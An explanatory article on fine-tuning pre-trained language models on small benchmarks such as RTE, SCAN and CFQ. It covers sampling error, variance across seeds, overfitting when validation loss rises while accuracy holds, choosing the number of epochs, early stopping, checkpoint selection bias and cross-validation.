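# Fine-tuning large pre-trained models on small benchmarks: training length, overfitting and repeated runs

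## What a fine-tuned benchmark score measures

Fine-tuning takes an already trained model and trains it further on data from one task. The earlier training, called pre-training, uses a very large body of text and a general exercise, such as filling in missing words. It sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights using labelled examples of the task, often only a few thousand. Researchers commonly test a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it on a small benchmark (a public dataset with known answers) and reporting its accuracy, the share of held-back examples it gets right. That accuracy depends on the model, but also on how long the fine-tuning ran, the data the researchers used to decide when to stop, and the random numbers used in the run.

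### One small task, from data to score

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is a yes/no task in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks. The model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "Ana sold her bakery in Porto last spring" implies that Ana once owned a bakery, but not that she has left Porto. The actual pairs come from news and Wikipedia and from four rounds of a research competition, according to *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025). The label "not entailment" covers both contradictions and claims that the first text leaves open. The dataset is small. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 2,490 training pairs, 277 validation pairs and 3,000 test pairs.

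In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on this task with standard settings. BERT is a language model from Google, and its large version has 340 million weights. A new last layer, whose 2,048 weights start as random numbers, turns BERT's output into one of the two labels.

At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of training pairs, 16 in this recipe, and computes how far its predictions are from the correct labels. It then changes every weight slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. The learning rate, here 0.00002, scales the size of the change. One pass through all 2,490 pairs is called an epoch and takes 156 steps. The recipe runs for three epochs, or about 468 steps.

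A random number generator sets the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training pairs. The seed is the number that starts the generator. Changing only the seed produces a different trained model. Each execution of the fine-tuning recipe is called a run.

The finished model then labels pairs that were not in its training data. Researchers use one set of these pairs, the validation set, to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of epochs. They keep another, the test set, for a final measurement after all the choices are made. GLUE keeps the RTE test labels hidden, and papers often report validation accuracy instead. Dodge and colleagues compare validation accuracies, including 70.0% and 70.4% for BERT from two earlier papers. The validation set has 277 pairs, so these two results differ by one correct answer, 194 against 195. A model that always gave the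 more common label would score 53%.

### Three quantities behind one number

A reported score of 70% on RTE means that one trained model got 70% of one set of examples right, and there is no reason to doubt it as a statement about that model and those examples. But most readers want to know more broadly how often the model would be right on all examples of the same kind, including those nobody has written down. The recipe's mean accuracy is broader still, because it averages that figure over many runs with new random seeds.

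Write p̂ for the score, p for the model's accuracy on all such examples and μ for the recipe's mean. Then

p̂ − μ = (p̂ − p) + (p − μ).

The first bracket is the luck of the test examples, and the second is the luck of the run. With one seed, a recipe with a mean accuracy of 70% might produce a model that is right 72% of the time, and that model might score 69% on a slightly hard set of test examples. A reader who sees only the reported 69% cannot tell that the seed raised the score and the test examples lowered it.

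Which quantity matters depends on the claim. For someone who intends to use this particular trained model, p matters and the seeds that were never drawn are irrelevant. A claim that one pre-trained model fine-tunes better than another, or that longer training helps, is about μ, which a single run estimates poorly when results vary a lot between runs. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), a study of the Transformer, the standard network design for language models, reports "very high" variance across seeds in most of its results. The researchers tried to base their conclusions only on effects large enough to be clear despite that variance.

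### The error from a finite test set

The gap between p̂ and p has a simple formula. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right with probability p, a single answer has variance p(1 − p). The average of m independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/m, and the square root of this,

√(p(1 − p)/m),

is the standard error of the score, the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on all such examples. Since p is unknown, the observed score takes its place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this standard error beside every score, and gets a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors up and down. The reasoning treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

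An accuracy of 70% on 277 RTE examples has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277), or about 2.75 points. The 95% interval is therefore about plus or minus 5.4 points, from 64.6% to 75.4%. The 0.4-point difference between the two published BERT scores is too small to show which paper had the better model. The hidden test set of 3,000 pairs would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 1.6 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples, so an interval of plus or minus one point at this accuracy would need about 8,100.

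Errors of this size affect real rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public leaderboard of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

The formula can also understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that the examples are independent. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage can get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

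### The spread across runs

Researchers can't estimate how much a score would vary between seeds from the number of test examples and the score alone. They have to repeat the training with different seeds and look at the spread of scores.

Suppose five runs of one recipe score 67, 69, 70, 71 and 73%, giving a mean of 70%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 20. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 5, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 2.2 points. This is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the mean, 1.0 point, which is how far the average of five runs typically lies from the average of a great many. The 95% confidence interval for the recipe's mean is 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, or 2.78 times the standard error. The multiplier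 is 2.78 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples because five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true mean, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

A table could correctly report the same five runs as 70 ± 2.2, 70 ± 1.0 or 70 ± 2.8, depending on whether the ± gives the standard deviation, the standard error or the confidence interval. More runs would shrink the standard error and the confidence interval, but the standard deviation would only stabilize, because it measures how much the recipe's scores vary from run to run. A ± is close to useless if the table doesn't explain which of these it is. Under the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source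 of variation it captures.

The source matters as much as the formula. If all five runs answered the same 277 questions, and those questions happened to be easy, then all five scores are too high together and their spread gives no hint of it. Fifty runs would not help either. For a single run with a fresh seed and a fresh test set, the two kinds of luck add up as variances:

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m,

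where Var(p) is the variance of the model's accuracy from run to run and E[...] is an average over runs. With run-to-run variation of 2 points and the 2.75 points from RTE's validation set, a single score would typically miss the recipe's mean by about 3.4 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total variance in chatbot evaluations into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance. Prediction variance arises because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently twice with its weights unchanged. This differs from the variance between fine-tuning runs, which produce different weights.

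### SCAN: commands into actions

RTE draws its training and validation examples from much the same material. Other benchmarks deliberately make the test examples differ from the training examples, to test whether a model has learned the rules behind the data. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN for this purpose. SCAN pairs each of 20,910 commands, written in an artificial English of 13 words, with the one sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is right.

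The dataset has several splits, which are fixed divisions into training and test examples. The random split, which later papers call "simple", uses 80% of the commands for training and 20% for testing. The full test commands don't appear in training, but their parts appear there many times. Without pre-training, Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command word by word. The best averaged 99.8% over five runs.

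Their held-out-command splits are much stricter. In one, "jump" appears in training only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in every combination, and the test consists of the combinations with "jump". Someone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" should manage "jump twice", but the best network scored 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the networks had already seen the action LTURN in many contexts during training, through commands such as "walk left".

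The length split puts the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions into the training set and the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48, into the test set. The best result was 20.8%. Length is only part of the difficulty. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. A model that cannot work out this one pattern therefore fails most of the test.

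The sampling formula does not apply to claims about SCAN's own long commands, because the length test includes every SCAN command above the cutoff. The score is the model's accuracy on that whole population, and the only uncertainty is how another run would have scored. Sampling error matters for broader claims about long commands in general, and the formula then has to account for the fact that the 3,920 examples mostly share one pattern, so they count as far fewer than 3,920 independent ones.

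*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) calls a split "in-distribution" if the training and test examples are drawn at random from the same pool, as in "simple". It calls a split a "generalization" split if the test examples differ systematically from the training examples.

### CFQ and the MCD splits

Holding out one verb or cutting at one length tests a single, rather arbitrary kind of novelty. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a split that varied the combinations across the board, and a more realistic dataset to apply it to. Their Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) holds 239,357 English questions, most of them about films and the people who make them, each with a query in the database language SPARQL that would fetch the answer. For "Was M0 a screenwriter" the model must produce

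select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}

in which M0 stands in for a person's name.

The researchers generated all the questions from a set of rules and recorded which rules went into each. They call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. In their example, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". The test questions have the same parts as the training questions, in the same proportions, but in new combinations.

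To apply this to a whole dataset they needed a measure of how far two sets differ. If p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test sets, the divergence is

1 − Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α),

which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they chose 0.1, so that it matters much more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. A search procedure then builds the two sets example by example, pushing the compound divergence as high as it will go while holding the atom divergence at or below 0.02. The results are the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, three for CFQ and three for SCAN. On the CFQ ones compound divergence is about 0.7, against zero for a random split.

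Three kinds of network, none of them pre-trained, scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split of CFQ but between 14.9% and 18.9% on the MCD splits, with about 96,000 training questions in either case. The MCD figures are averages over the three splits and five runs. The networks reached 29% to 37% on the first split, so the other two must have been much harder. With roughly 12,000 test questions per split, sampling error is under one point either way, far smaller than the effect of the choice of split.

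In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the pre-trained model T5 on both tasks and reported their results in one large table. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals in the MCD columns and standard deviations in all the others. For five runs, the ± value for a confidence interval is about 1.24 times the standard deviation, so the two kinds of column are less comparable than they look.

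Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that prompting a large language model with worked examples, without fine-tuning, reached 99.7% on SCAN and 95% on CFQ's MCD splits. In contrast, the fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights in Fu and Liu's *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) averaged 79% to 84% on the CFQ splits and only 12% to 23% on SCAN's length split.

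## What too much and too little training does on a small dataset

Papers give the length of fine-tuning in steps or in epochs. With N training examples and a batch size of B,

epochs = steps × B / N.

The three-epoch RTE recipe takes about 470 steps. QNLI, another GLUE task, has about 105,000 training pairs, so three epochs take about 19,600 steps. On RTE, that many steps would be 126 passes through the data. A step count that suits a large dataset therefore repeats a small one far more often, while a fixed number of epochs gives the small dataset very few updates. Either choice can lead to poor results. In Furrer and colleagues' experiments, training T5 for 256,000 steps made it overfit SCAN, meaning it fitted the training examples more closely but did worse on new ones.

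Most recipes also tie the learning rate to the planned length of training. In the usual BERT recipe, it rises from zero over the first tenth of the steps and then falls linearly back to zero. After three epochs, the learning rate is at 94% of its peak in a 20-epoch run but has reached zero in a three-epoch run, so a fair comparison of training lengths needs a separate run for each length.

### Too few steps: the case from BERT

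BERT's developers recommended three epochs for the GLUE tasks, and most later papers adopted this. On the smallest tasks, the same recipe gave very different scores with different seeds, and researchers usually blamed the lack of data. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested this explanation by cutting three larger GLUE datasets down to 1,000 random examples each and fine-tuning BERT with 25 seeds. Three epochs now lasted only about 190 steps, and the scores varied much more than on the full data.

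A second set of runs used the same 1,000 examples but trained for as many steps as three epochs of the full dataset would take. This meant 11 passes for MRPC (recognizing paraphrases), 26 for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 314 for QNLI. The spread of scores across runs shrank almost to its size with the full dataset, so most of the extra instability came from too few training steps. Having fewer examples still lowered the average scores.

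Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, measured how longer training changes the average score. They tried lengths of up to 3,200 steps, chose the best for each dataset on validation data with eight seeds, then trained for that length with 20 seeds and scored the results on separate test examples. For comparison, three epochs on 1,000 examples take only 96 steps at their batch size of 32. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, a three-label relative of RTE, longer training raised mean accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% and cut the standard deviation from 4.2 points to 1.1. On the full RTE dataset, mean accuracy rose less, from 69.5% to 72.3%. On the full MRPC and CoLA datasets, the means dropped slightly, by less than one standard deviation. No single length suited every task, and the researchers advise tuning it for each dataset when results are unstable. Their design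 favored long runs because they checked each run ten times on validation data and could stop early, which would have hidden a late decline.

Few steps did so badly partly because of the software. BERT's optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, was a version of the common Adam method with one correction missing. Adam scales its updates using running averages that start at zero, and the correction makes up for that start by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

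√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t).

At step 10 this correction factor is 0.15, so without it the update is about 6.5 times as large as it should be. At step 470, where the RTE recipe ends, the update is still 1.6 times as large as it should be, and the excess doesn't fall to about 3% until step 3,000. Runs on small datasets therefore used oversized updates throughout, while runs on large ones did so only early in training. Zhang and colleagues found that training for enough extra steps could eventually compensate for the missing correction.

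Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction and training for 20 epochs, about 3,100 steps on RTE. With both changes, mean RTE accuracy over 25 seeds rose from 50.9% to 67.3%, and fewer runs failed. The optimizer change probably accounts for much of the gain, because the three-epoch runs of Zhang and colleagues, which used the correction, already averaged 69.5%, though on a different selection of RTE pairs.

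Mosbach and colleagues found that validation accuracy did not fall in ten successful 20-epoch runs on RTE, even though training loss came close to zero. They concluded that overfitting was not an issue, but they based this on validation accuracy, and overfitting can raise a model's validation loss while its accuracy stays the same.

### Rising loss with steady accuracy

For a task with fixed labels, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer. Validation loss is the average of this loss over the validation set. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

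Take 100 validation examples, of which the model gets 90 right. At first it gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on those 90, and 0.1 on the ten it gets wrong. After more training the figures are 0.99 and 0.001. The mean loss goes from

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33

to

0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 6.908 = 0.70.

The loss has more than doubled, but accuracy is still 90%. The model has become more confident in all its answers, and the ten wrong ones now make up nearly all of the loss, since a single confident mistake can add to it without limit.

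Ordinary training pushes a model toward overconfidence. Once the model labels nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further mainly by becoming more confident, and that confidence carries over to new examples, including those it gets wrong. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that the training loss reaches its minimum only at a probability of exactly 1, which would take infinitely large weights. In the paper's example, an image classifier's average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150 while its training loss broadly kept falling. Accuracy can improve even as the test loss rises. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the test error on CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, fell from 29% to 27% while the model was overfitting as measured by its loss. Overconfidence harms anyone who relies on the probabilities,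 say to pass doubtful cases to a person, but a benchmark that only counts right answers won't show it.

When a model writes text, loss and accuracy can diverge for a second reason. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to one reference answer, word by word, although many other answers may be just as good. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on worked solutions to problems. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the mean loss. On the programming test HumanEval, perplexity rose from 1.8 after two epochs to 4.1 after ten, while the share of problems solved rose from 47.0% to 50.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 and accuracy from 21.6% to 25.0%. The GPQA accuracies are weak evidence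 because guessing among the four options would also give 25%.

They then looked for hidden drawbacks by comparing the model after three and after ten epochs of training on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems close to the training data, the score rose from 75.6% to 76.4%. On six less similar test sets, the average fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. With a harmless opening phrase added to the GSM8K prompts, the ten-epoch model did worse by 1.7 points. It also gained less from several attempts at each question, because its answers varied less. These losses are modest, and about half of the decline on the six test sets came from one of them, while the score on another improved.

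### Two epochs or eight

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. They trained for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run and a full learning-rate schedule for each length. They used both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They measured validation loss, a score on the trained task (mostly judged by a language model), and accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions.

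In every combination of 8-billion-weight model, method and task, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose through the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights overfitted faster. The task score held steady or rose through eight epochs, but IFEval accuracy fell in about half of the combinations, and fell steeply on tasks that involve many instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the customer-support task, it dropped from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent these drops. The researchers held the seeds fixed, so a single figure such as 0.34 could differ in another run, and patterns that recur across models and tasks are stronger evidence.

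O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the steady task score could easily miss overfitting. To create the training examples, they had a model draft an answer, graded the draft with the task's own evaluation, and had the model revise it until it passed. The judge used the same standard, so a model that copies its training data more and more closely could still score well. The researchers use IFEval as a cross-check because it had no part in making the data.

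Another part of the study kept training at one epoch and varied the learning rate and batch size. In those runs, lower validation loss did go with higher task scores, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). Validation loss was a reasonable guide to the best learning rate, but using it to decide when to stop would have ended training at about two epochs, even though the judge rated eight epochs as good or better.

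For three of the tasks, O'Neill and colleagues also trained with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples. The extra data lowered the validation loss, but four epochs still always gave a higher loss than one or two. When the total number of examples processed was the same, fewer passes over 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than more passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average, but this partly reflects longer training because no run on 15,000 examples processed the same total as a run on 10,000. IFEval accuracy fell between one and four epochs in ten of the 12 cases, by 0.15 on average, though each score rests on only 50 prompts.

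A last experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of the learning rate. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs twice, once at a constant learning rate and once with the usual decay. The validation losses were almost the same, 0.13 and 0.14, but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the decaying one. The constant rate also gave a lower task score. Both models had seen the same examples eight times, so repetition alone can't explain the loss of instruction-following. O'Neill and colleagues ran each setting once and treat the results as indicative only.

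### Repeating a small set of reasoning examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fresh data. Their training examples are long chains of thought, in which a stronger model works through a problem in up to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. They used a batch size of one, so each example produced one update, and compared different ways to divide 51,200 updates between fresh and repeated examples. These ranged from one pass through 51,200 examples to 256 passes through 200. Each combination was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. They had picked the learning rate for the single pass through the large set, which, if anything, should have favoured fresh data.

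The scores below are average accuracies in percent on GPQA and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. The figures in brackets are training token accuracy, the percentage of tokens in the training answers that match the model's top guess.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
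| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

All three models more than doubled their score between one epoch and eight. The hyperparameter list gives only one seed, and an AIME edition has 30 problems, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Gains of around 20 points in three different models are much harder to attribute to chance.

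Kopiczko and colleagues propose using training token accuracy to decide when to stop, because improvement levels off once the model has memorized its training set. That works well for Olmo3-7B. But Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1% and was more than six points worse by the time it had memorized everything, so stopping a little before 100% would have been better. The declines lower in the table could come from the extra repetition itself or from the smaller number of different examples that comes with it.

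Much of the improvement came from Olmo3-7B learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, it often kept reasoning until it ran out of space, and unfinished answers count as wrong. The appendix breaks down its 792 attempts at GPQA questions. After one epoch, the model finished 31% of them, and 43% of the finished answers were correct. After 16 epochs, it finished 99%, and 41% of those were correct. Overall accuracy rose from 13% to 40%, while accuracy among finished answers barely changed. The model's reasoning may still have improved, because the answers it finished after one epoch may have been to easier questions.

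An experiment with faulty training data supports the same conclusion. After 16 epochs of training on chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer, Olmo3-7B scored 29% on GPQA, compared with 23% after training on chains that ended in a correct one. The two AIME scores were close. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, although the wrong chains may also have come from harder, more instructive problems.

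As in the business tasks, validation loss rose with the number of epochs while benchmark scores improved. Kopiczko and colleagues also checked for damage to other abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. All the fine-tuned models lost some accuracy, but those trained repeatedly on 200 examples lost less than those trained for the same number of steps on fresh examples.

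### How far the findings conflict

The two 2026 studies agree that many passes over the same examples worsen validation loss, even though scores on the trained task can hold or improve. Their advice differs because O'Neill and colleagues compared fresh and repeated data mainly by loss, while Kopiczko and colleagues used benchmark accuracy. The BERT studies also based their recommendation of long training on task scores.

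The results for other abilities are harder to reconcile, because repetition lowered IFEval scores in one study but did not lower MMLU scores in the other. Three differences could explain this. First, the eight-epoch runs on business tasks took eight times as many steps as the one-epoch runs, so the damage could come from the amount of training rather than the repetition, whereas the reasoning study held the number of steps constant. Second, IFEval requires the model to write a response that obeys instructions, while the MMLU test only compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. Third, the reasoning study started from models that had not yet had any instruction training, so they had less instruction-following skill to lose. Measuring IFEval after equal numbers of steps on repeated and on fresh data would show which of these differences matters.

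How many epochs a model can train for before it overfits also depends on the learning rate. Ruan and colleagues found that perplexity on GSM8K rose clearly within ten epochs at a rate of 0.0002. At a tenth of that rate, it stayed fairly low for ten epochs and reached a similar level only in a 20-epoch run. The turning point also varies with the data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), validation loss on clinical data kept falling until epoch 7, although the models were already reproducing much more of the training text by epoch 3 or 4. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in every domain tested, the target data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfitted. The two-epoch limit therefore applies to particular models, tasks and learning rates.

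How much training a model needs also depends on what it still has to learn. BERT needs enough steps to make its new last layer useful, and the reasoning models had to learn to finish their answers. The models in the business study had apparently learned most of what the judge rewarded within the first few epochs.

Each SCAN command has exactly one correct output, so a rising validation loss can't come from good answers that merely differ from the reference. It can still come from overconfidence on commands the model already got wrong. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, which is what matters for a benchmark with generalization splits, could also fall while accuracy on commands like those in training stays high. Similarly, the model of Ruan and colleagues kept its score on GSM8K but did worse on less similar problems.

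## Choosing the training length with held-out data from the same benchmark

The best training length depends on the model, the task and the learning rate, so researchers usually have to find it by experiment. They set aside some labelled examples as a validation set, train on the rest, and track the validation score during training. This is harder on a small benchmark, because each example set aside is one fewer to train on, and a small validation set gives a noisy score. The running example here is a task with 1,000 labelled examples, a batch size of 32, and a separate test set used only at the end.

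### Early stopping, step by step

The researcher first splits the 1,000 examples at random, say into 800 for training and 200 for validation. One epoch then takes 25 steps. Before training, the researcher also chooses three settings. The evaluation interval is the number of steps between checks on the validation set. The metric is the score measured at each check. The patience is the number of checks in a row without a new best score after which training stops.

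If a check gives the best score so far, the software saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights) and resets the count of failed checks to zero. When the count reaches the patience, training ends and the software restores the saved checkpoint. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the same rule, in which the final model is the one with the smallest validation error and any training after that point is discarded.

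Suppose the software checks validation accuracy once per epoch, and the results after epochs 5 to 13 are 70.0, 72.0, 71.5, 71.0, 72.5, 74.0, 73.5, 73.0 and 73.5%. With a patience of two, the run ends after epoch 8 and returns the model from epoch 6. With a patience of three, the run continues past epoch 9 because accuracy there is 72.5%, one validation example better than the 72.0% at epoch 6. Accuracy then peaks at 74.0% at epoch 10, and the run ends after epoch 13, having trained for 325 steps to find a checkpoint at step 250.

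Early stopping with a short patience can also end a run on a temporary plateau. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) describes pre-training a large image model whose progress looked flat after eight weeks of processor time but was clear after eight months. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter, but a plateau can still be mistaken for the end of progress.

Validation loss and accuracy can be best at very different training lengths, so researchers often choose the length using the metric they intend to report. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tunes BERT to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish texts. Validation loss began to rise after the early epochs, but the researchers decided when to stop using their main measure, macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

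*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), for example, uses at most 200 epochs, a patience of two epochs, and 100 validation examples. An accuracy near 70% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4.6 points, so with settings like these, noise alone could easily end a run.

### Stopping early under a decaying learning rate

Most recipes tie the learning rate to the planned length, so a long run stopped at step 250 differs from a run planned for 250 steps. Kolesnikov and colleagues, for example, divide the rate by ten after 30%, 60% and 90% of the steps, so a 500-step run has made only one of its three drops by step 250. The small updates at the end let the model settle, and a run stopped halfway misses most of them.

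O'Neill and colleagues compared constant and decaying learning rates in one-epoch LoRA runs on two of their business tasks. At their recommended rate of 0.001, the decaying schedule gave a lower validation loss in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average. At a tenth of that rate, the constant schedule was slightly better in all six. At three times the recommended rate, the constant runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoint. A run stopped partway through its decay is between the two schedules, so the harm from stopping early probably depends on how high the rate still is.

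One solution is to keep the learning rate constant when using early stopping, as in *Confident in a Confidence Score*. Another is to use early stopping only for a rough estimate of the training length, then compare complete schedules of, say, 5, 10 and 20 epochs. In the running example, these three schedules take 875 steps in total, compared with 325 for the single run with early stopping.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

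Picking the highest of many noisy scores favors checkpoints that were lucky on the validation set. Suppose a run produces n checkpoints that all have the same true accuracy p, and the validation set has m examples. The best score will exceed p by roughly

c × √(p(1 − p)/m) × √(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two checkpoints' scores, and c is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve: 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

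Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy p of 70% and are scored on the same 200 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors in these scores were independent, the highest score would average about 76%. Checkpoints from one run give mostly the same answers, so the highest score exceeds 70% by less. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it averages 72.7%. The chosen checkpoint would still get 70% on new examples, on average. When the checkpoints differ in true accuracy, choosing the one with the highest validation score usually helps, but that score still tends to be too high.

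The validation score used to choose a model can't also be the reported result. Researchers have to test the chosen model again on examples they didn't use to choose it. Published validation scores on RTE are probably too high where researchers also used the same 277 pairs to pick their checkpoint.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, observed this effect while fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled examples. They varied how often they checked the model and held the other settings fixed. On RTE, the standard deviation was 3.0 points for the validation score and 0.5 for the test score. The validation score also varied more than the test score on two other tasks, but less on a fourth. The researchers suspect that the gains on the validation set came partly from overfitting it.

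Trying more learning rates and training lengths gives more chances for one combination to score well by luck. Kolesnikov and colleagues tried 40 random combinations of settings on each of 19 image tasks, with 800 training and 200 validation images per task. The average score levelled off after about 20 trials, and further tuning overfitted the validation images.

In *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) measured the effect on four language models with 2 to 33 million weights. Each search covered 30 combinations of settings, with five checks per epoch for two to five epochs, which gave 300 to 750 checkpoints to choose from. Averaged over 240 searches per task, validation accuracy at the end of the search exceeded test accuracy by 0.2 points on SST-2, a film-review task with 8,980 validation examples, and by almost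 0.9 points on BoolQ, a reading task with 1,257. A validation set of 200 examples would have about 2.5 times as much sampling noise as BoolQ's, so a gap of around two points would be plausible.

Agbaria also measured overtuning, which happens when further search replaces a good choice with one that scores higher on validation but lower on the test set. The final choice fell short of the best earlier choice by 0.04 points of test accuracy on SST-2 and 0.28 on BoolQ. This measure can't be negative, and noise in the test scores alone would push its average above zero, so finding overtuning in every configuration is only weak evidence of a real effect. The losses are also small, so too much tuning in these searches did little harm to the chosen model. It mainly made the validation score misleading.

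### Cross-validation and repeated splits

Cross-validation reduces the noise by using every example for both training and validation. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the 1,000 examples into five parts of 200. Each of five runs trains on four parts and validates on the fifth. The researcher then averages the five validation curves into one curve based on 1,000 answers and chooses the number of epochs at its highest point. If the errors were independent, the standard error would fall from 3.2 points to about 1.4. The method requires five runs, and none of them should stop early, because the curves have to cover the same epochs. With a decaying learning rate, each candidate length needs its own five runs, so comparing four lengths takes 20.

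The number of folds also determines the size of the validation sets, so twenty folds would leave only 50 examples in each. With repeated random splitting, the researcher instead draws a new random split for each run, in the same proportions, and averages the results. More runs then reduce the noise without shrinking the validation sets, though some examples are used for validation several times and others perhaps never.

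Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on seven language tasks with 64 labelled examples each, using four runs per setting. Four-fold cross-validation used 48 examples for training and 16 for validation, while their repeated splits used 32 for each. The average rank correlation between the settings' validation and test scores was 0.72 for repeated splits and 0.44 for cross-validation. But the settings chosen by the two methods had nearly the same test score, 79.0 against 78.7. With only 32 labelled examples, repeated splits again had the higher correlation, but cross-validation led to the better test score, 74.6 against 73.6.

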